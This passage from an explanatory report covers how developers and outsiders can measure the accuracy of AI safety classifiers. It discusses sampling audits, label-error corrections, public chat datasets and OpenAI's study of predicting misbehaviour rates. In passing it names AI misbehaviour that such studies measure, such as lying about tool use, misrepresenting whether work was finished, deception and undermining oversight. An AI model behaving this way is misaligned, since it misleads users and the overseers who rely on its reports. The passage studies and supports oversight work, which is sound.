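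The formula also tends to overestimate recall when samples are small. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25 percent and the average estimate was 31 percent. The usual normal approximation gives unreliable ranges for recall, so Webber recommends simulating many plausible values of the two harmful shares and taking the range from the results. In the example above, simulating only the unflagged share gives a recall range of about 58 to 89 percent.

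### Looking where missed prompts are likely

Dividing the unflagged prompts further, by harm score, can make the estimate more precise. Suppose 800 of the 990 missed prompts are among the 40,000 unflagged prompts with the highest scores. If annotators label 2,500 of these 40,000 and 2,500 of the other 950,000, the standard error of the estimated number missed falls from about 440 to 290. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower-scoring group, where each missed prompt that annotators find adds 380 to the estimate.

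Pinterest goes further by giving every item a chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. The calculation divides each selected item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the risk scores affect the precision of the estimate but do not bias it. A small constant added to each score keeps every item's chance above zero. Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues found that using the scores increased the share of harmful items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

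Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised each score to a power γ. The confidence interval was 46 percent narrower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, which ignores the scores. At γ = 4, it was nearly three times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with little chance of selection received very large weights.

Selecting prompts for a guard audit using a different model's scores is safer. Harmful prompts that the guard confidently passes get its lowest scores, so an audit guided by those scores would rarely select them.

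Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a method that divides examples into groups and uses weighted selection within each group. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1 percent of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one ninth of that from random sampling. On a tumour dataset, weighted selection alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did better. On another set of digits, weighted selection alone did best. None of the datasets named in the paper involved moderation.

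### Labelling errors in a mostly harmless sample

When nearly every prompt is harmless, a few labelling mistakes can badly distort an estimate of recall, just as a detector's false positives distort an estimate of the base rate. If annotators wrongly mark 0.1 percent of harmless prompts as harmful, they will mislabel about five of the 5,000 unflagged prompts in the example, which is as many as the total number of harmful prompts found there.

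If the labeller's own recall r and false-positive rate f are known, a standard correction recovers the true harmful share from the measured one:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the annotators in the recall example catch 90 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly mark 0.05 percent of harmless ones as harmful. Correcting for these errors puts the share of harmful prompts at 33 percent among flagged prompts and 0.056 percent among the others, which raises estimated recall from 75 to 86 percent. The 0.05 percent error rate on harmless prompts accounts for this 11-point rise.

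Experts can reread all five prompts that the annotators flagged as harmful and a random selection of the other 4,995. Rereading only the five would remove false positives but would not catch any harmful prompts the annotators missed. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring r and f on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one, because a convenient set of clear examples would overstate the labeller's accuracy.

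### Combining model labels with human ones

A language model can label far more logged prompts than people can, but it makes systematic mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use its labels without trusting them. Suppose a model has labelled N prompts, and both the model and people have labelled another n. With f for the model's label and Y for the human one, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the estimated harmful share is

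(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the share that the model marks as harmful in the large sample. The second measures how far the model overstates harm on the prompts that people also labelled, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

When N is much larger than n, the width depends mainly on how often the model and the people disagree.

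The method requires that both samples come from the same traffic and that the model was not trained on the human labels used in the calculation. The correction can't be based on labels from the synthetic test set, because the model may make different mistakes on synthetic text.

When harm is rare, it is hard to make the estimate more precise by adding a model's labels to the human ones. Suppose a model marks 0.36 percent of 200,000 unflagged prompts as harmful. On the 5,000 that people also read, it marks 20, including all five that the people marked. Those 15 false alarms mean it overstates harm by 0.30 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.06 percent. But the interval is ±0.15 points, compared with ±0.09 from the human labels alone, because the false alarms add more uncertainty than the model's 200,000 labels remove.

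*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) reduces this problem by multiplying every model label by a number λ. At λ = 0 the method uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In this example, λ = 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.09 percent and an interval about 13 percent narrower than with human labels alone, a modest gain for 200,000 model labels.

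The best λ has to be estimated from the data, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that model labels improve the estimate only if they correlate well enough with the true ones. For normally distributed data with n human labels, the minimum correlation is 1 / √(n/2 − 2), which is 0.14 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 5,000. Harm labels are far from normally distributed, so when only five of 5,000 are positive, the required correlation is probably higher than this formula gives.

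To estimate recall, the developer can use the method separately on flagged and unflagged prompts and put the two corrected shares of harmful prompts into Webber's formula. The method is likely to help more with the flagged prompts, where harm is common.

### Silent runs and repeated audits

Before a new classifier blocks anything, the developer can run it on live traffic and record its outputs without acting on them. This shows how many messages it would flag and how much computing it needs, and lets people read the flagged messages. Anthropic measured the 0.05 percent flag rate of its 2026 classifiers this way. The developer can't measure recall from such a run unless people also label some of the unflagged messages, and can't learn how users would react to being blocked.

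The developer should repeat the audit at regular intervals and whenever the policy, the chatbot or the user base changes. Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Some methods produce confidence intervals that stay valid however often the results are checked. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested one that combines model and human labels. To estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines to a given precision, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative. However, 55 percent of the headlines were misinformation, so the reduction may not hold for rare harms.

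Pinterest monitors harmful content using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day from language models, enough to detect weekly changes of about 5 to 6.5 percent in how common that content is. Before accepting a sudden rise as real, the team relabels the same items and has experts review those that affect the estimate most, since a change in the labelling model can look like a change in the traffic. For the same reason, the team keeps the labelling model fixed where possible and tests every update on items that experts have labelled.

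Each audit of a guard also produces labelled failures that are useful for training. Once a developer uses them to retrain the guard or choose its threshold, they are no longer an independent test, so the next audit needs a fresh sample.

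## What can outsiders check without access to the logs?

Outsiders usually test a guard on real messages with two public collections of chatbot conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who received free access on the website Hugging Face after agreeing, on two consent screens, to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Those users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Neither service required an account.

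| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Chatbots | GPT-3.5 (76% of conversations) and GPT-4 | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half of the conversations |
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| Users, counted by IP address | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Average tokens per user message | 296 | 70 |
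| User messages flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API | 6.1% | 3.1%, from a small sample |

Neither group of users represents chatbot users in general. Zhao and colleagues think most of their users were connected with the IT community, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make from a registered account. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to send adversarial and explicit prompts early.

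The share of harmful messages also depended on the chatbot. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the Moderation API flagged a user message in 3 percent of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, and in 23 percent of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Any base rate an outsider takes from this dataset therefore depends partly on which models people could choose.

Both collections contain a lot of repetition. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. In WildChat, seven jailbreaks that were circulating online appear nearly 10,000 times, and 211 users sent all 3,903 copies of the most common one. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring such logs, also found odd concentrations of topics, including a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

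The harm labels come from automatic filters, which makes recall hard to measure. On WildChat's user messages, the Moderation API flagged 6.1 percent and Detoxify, another filter, flagged 8.1 percent, but both flagged only 3.7 percent. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic. If all the flags from both filters were right, the Moderation API missed at least 42 percent of the toxic messages. Sexual content made up 89 percent of the Moderation API's flags, so a guard that caught all of that content and nothing else would have 89 percent recall against the API's labels.

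The newest messages in the original WildChat are more than two and a half years old. A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but its later part has huge spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studies how people's use of chatbots changes over time, avoided most of these spikes by using only conversations from before September 2024.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

OpenAI can compare WildChat with its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll did this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), using Deployment Simulation, a method for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after release.

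Williams and colleagues developed the method, which cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. A second model grades each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is its predicted rate. Williams and colleagues normally start from recent ChatGPT conversations, while Sheahan and Carroll started from about 100,000 WildChat conversations.

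Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, in 19 categories. They compared each prediction with the production rate, which they estimated from at least roughly 200,000 conversations per model. The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the prediction is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so predictions this rough can still separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a model meets a target rate.

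Recent logs gave better predictions. Williams and colleagues measured the error as

max(p / q, q / p)

where p is the predicted rate and q is the production rate, so a prediction that is twice or half the true rate has an error of 2. Across three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent logs. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

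Even with recent logs, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay unchanged from the previous model. They were usually more accurate for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Outsiders can't use the no-change assumption because they don't know the previous rates.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's grader could read. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories, such as concealed uncertainty, rose only from 3.6 to 4.0.

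WildChat was a much poorer substitute for agent traffic. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agentic use, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was finished. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a single greeting.

Williams and colleagues also compared representative prompts with difficult ones from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation, which consists of production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison covered 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment Simulation with recent logs predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were ties in the extremism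 category, where they had produced no unsafe replies from any model. Because both sets of prompts came from real users, the weak result is more likely due to how OpenAI selected the difficult prompts than to who wrote them. A test made entirely of difficult cases may therefore be a poor guide to production rates, whether the prompts are real or synthetic.

### From chatbot behaviour to classifier accuracy

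OpenAI's test measured how often chatbots misbehave, not how accurately a safety classifier detects misbehaviour. WildChat could predict the rate of misbehaviour well but the classifier's accuracy badly. Suppose a chatbot gives 30 harmful replies per 100,000 both on WildChat and in production. A classifier might catch 27 of the 30 on WildChat, where most involve sexual role-play, but only 15 of the 30 in production, where more involve fraud. The predicted rate of misbehaviour would be exactly right, but the classifier's recall would be 90 percent on WildChat and 50 percent in production.

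WildChat conversations are more relevant for testing reply classifiers than prompt classifiers. An outsider can replay them with a current chatbot and run the classifier on the new replies. This is better than using the stored replies, most of which GPT-3.5 wrote. A prompt classifier would still be tested on messages from 2023 and 2024, which can't contain newer jailbreaks or slang.

Public conversations are most useful for measuring false positives. An outsider can run a classifier on a random sample of a public collection, read the messages it flags, and estimate its false-positive rate on that collection. For two of Anthropic's 2026 systems, the refusal rate on WildChat was within a factor of three of the rate on Anthropic's own traffic, but those systems covered only a narrow set of harms. If more developers published flag rates for both WildChat and their own traffic, outsiders could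 learn how much to adjust a WildChat result for different products.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four labs. Each model replied to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged replies containing anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight, in synthetic conversations. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.973.

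Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and are unsure which is right. The first is that replies to ordinary prompts may reveal a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as complying too readily or making things up, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

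The comparison has some weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

The agreement suggests that a synthetic test can rank chatbots much as real prompts do. It doesn't show that the failure rates match, because two tests can produce the same ranking even if one finds ten times as many failures. For guards, even the ranking can change. YuFeng-XGuard and WildGuard swapped places between OR-Bench's synthetic prompts and WildChat's real ones.

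### Why public test data wear out

A public collection of real messages stops being an independent test once developers train on it. Zheng and colleagues, who released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, trained a moderation model on some of its messages and tested it on 110 others. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, but the test couldn't show how well it would do on messages from another site.

Many guards are now trained on these collections. WildGuard's training data includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists ToxicChat's training half and WildChat among its sources. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* used ToxicChat for both training and testing. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* lists 384 ToxicChat items in its training set.

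A guard can score much higher on a dataset if it was trained on another part of the same dataset. The version of LR-GUARD that Islam and colleagues trained on ToxicChat scored 13 to 14 points higher on ToxicChat's test half than the versions trained on other datasets. Keeping the test half out of training prevents a guard from memorising the answers, but both halves come from the same website in the same two weeks, and the same four researchers labelled them. A guard can learn what those users typed and what those researchers counted as toxic, and neither may apply to a new product.

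A guard can also be exposed to a collection indirectly. Han and colleagues took the jailbreak tactics for WildGuard's synthetic prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, so a guard trained on WildGuard's data is also trained on tactics from those collections. Anthropic used WildChat to set thresholds, which makes a later false-positive rate on WildChat less informative. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat both include messages from the Vicuna demo in April 2023, so some ToxicChat test messages may also be in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

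Outsiders can sometimes detect whether a guard saw the test items during training. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes searching the training data for the test items, if the data are public. If they aren't, a tester can check whether the guard finds the test text unusually predictable or can reproduce parts of it. These two checks require a guard that outputs text or probabilities, so outsiders can learn very little from a hosted guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

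A simpler precaution is to test a guard only on messages written after its developers finished collecting training data. WildChat's timestamps make this possible for older guards, but the latest messages in WildChat-4.8M are from July 2025, before Qwen3Guard and every 2026 guard were released.

New messages will also become less useful for testing if their collectors publish them all. An independent group could collect messages through a free chatbot, as Zhao and colleagues did, and keep some of them private for testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on hidden datasets. According to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026), the programme will begin with image analysis, so it does not yet offer a test for guards.

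### What a developer's report should disclose

An outsider can judge a score much better if the developer publishes a few facts about the data:

| What to disclose | How an outsider can use it |
|---|---|
| Where the harmful and the harmless items came from | Look for differences in style that could act as shortcuts |
| Which models generated the text | Test the guard on text from other models and from people |
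| Who or what assigned the labels, and how often people agreed | Estimate label errors and see whether the guard could share them |
| The full label policy | Separate policy differences from mistakes |
| The base rate, with recall and the false-positive rate | Calculate precision for a different product |
| Overlap between training and test data | Decide how independent the test is |
| Results on real traffic | Check whether the other scores carry over |

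Developers can report results on real traffic without releasing messages. Suppose a guard flagged 100 of 50,000 randomly chosen messages, and reviewers found that 70 of the flags were wrong. An outsider could calculate a precision of 30 percent and a false-positive rate of about 0.14 percent. Estimating recall would still require a labelled sample of the messages the guard passed.

Recent reports vary most in how they describe their sources. HaloGuard's developers give counts for each external source and each kind of harmless prompt. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* has an appendix on sources, licensing and duplicate removal. Its developers also reported how much of two test sets they found in their training data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a guard from the games company Roblox, breaks down its training examples by source.

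The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the mix of languages in its 1.19 million samples but not the share that people wrote. It does disclose that the developers used base models, which have had no safety training, to write unsafe replies. Qwen3Guard could therefore have learned to treat the style of a base model as a sign of harm. This disclosure lets outsiders test for that shortcut.

Qwen's developers also disclose how they labelled their data. Several Qwen models voted on each label, and the safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled validation set. Since Qwen3Guard is built on a Qwen model, it may share some of the labelling models' mistakes.

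Outsiders can often read only part of the label policy. Qwen publishes short definitions of its nine categories. HaloGuard's developers describe the structure of their 46-part policy and print one part in full as an example. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes one test in which the models received internal policies and another in which they received a short prompt adapted from those policies, but it doesn't include the text of either.

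Detailed error rates can expose mistakes in a developer's report. One HaloGuard table gives the larger model a false-positive rate of 4.7 percent and a miss rate of 7.7 percent, while another gives 3.5 and 9.6 percent. The developers conclude from one table that the extra size mainly reduces missed prompts, and from the other that it mainly reduces false alarms. A company choosing between the two sizes can't tell from the report which conclusion is right. If the developers had published only the average F1, which differs by 0.1 points at most, outsiders would not have noticed the contradiction.

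In these three reports, Qwen, HaloGuard's developers and OpenAI don't say how often their guards were wrong on a live product's traffic. OpenAI includes a test called Production Benchmarks, whose conversations are meant to resemble production data. But that test measures whether the gpt-oss-safeguard models give safe replies when used as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, rather than how well they classify text.

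### Official guidance

Official guidance on benchmarks is new and does not yet fill these gaps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the recommended practices are voluntary.

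A second document, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. It also recommends that evaluators state their assumptions. For a synthetic test, these include an assumption about which wider set the prompts represent.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, has also published best practices for running evaluations. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results, or test safeguards, including automated tests of refusals. These are the subjects a reader of a guard's score most needs help with. In August 2026, NIST invited people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists, to comment on another draft, NIST AI 200-2. For now, a company buying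 a guard has to ask the developer for the facts in the table above, and can make disclosing them a condition of the contract.
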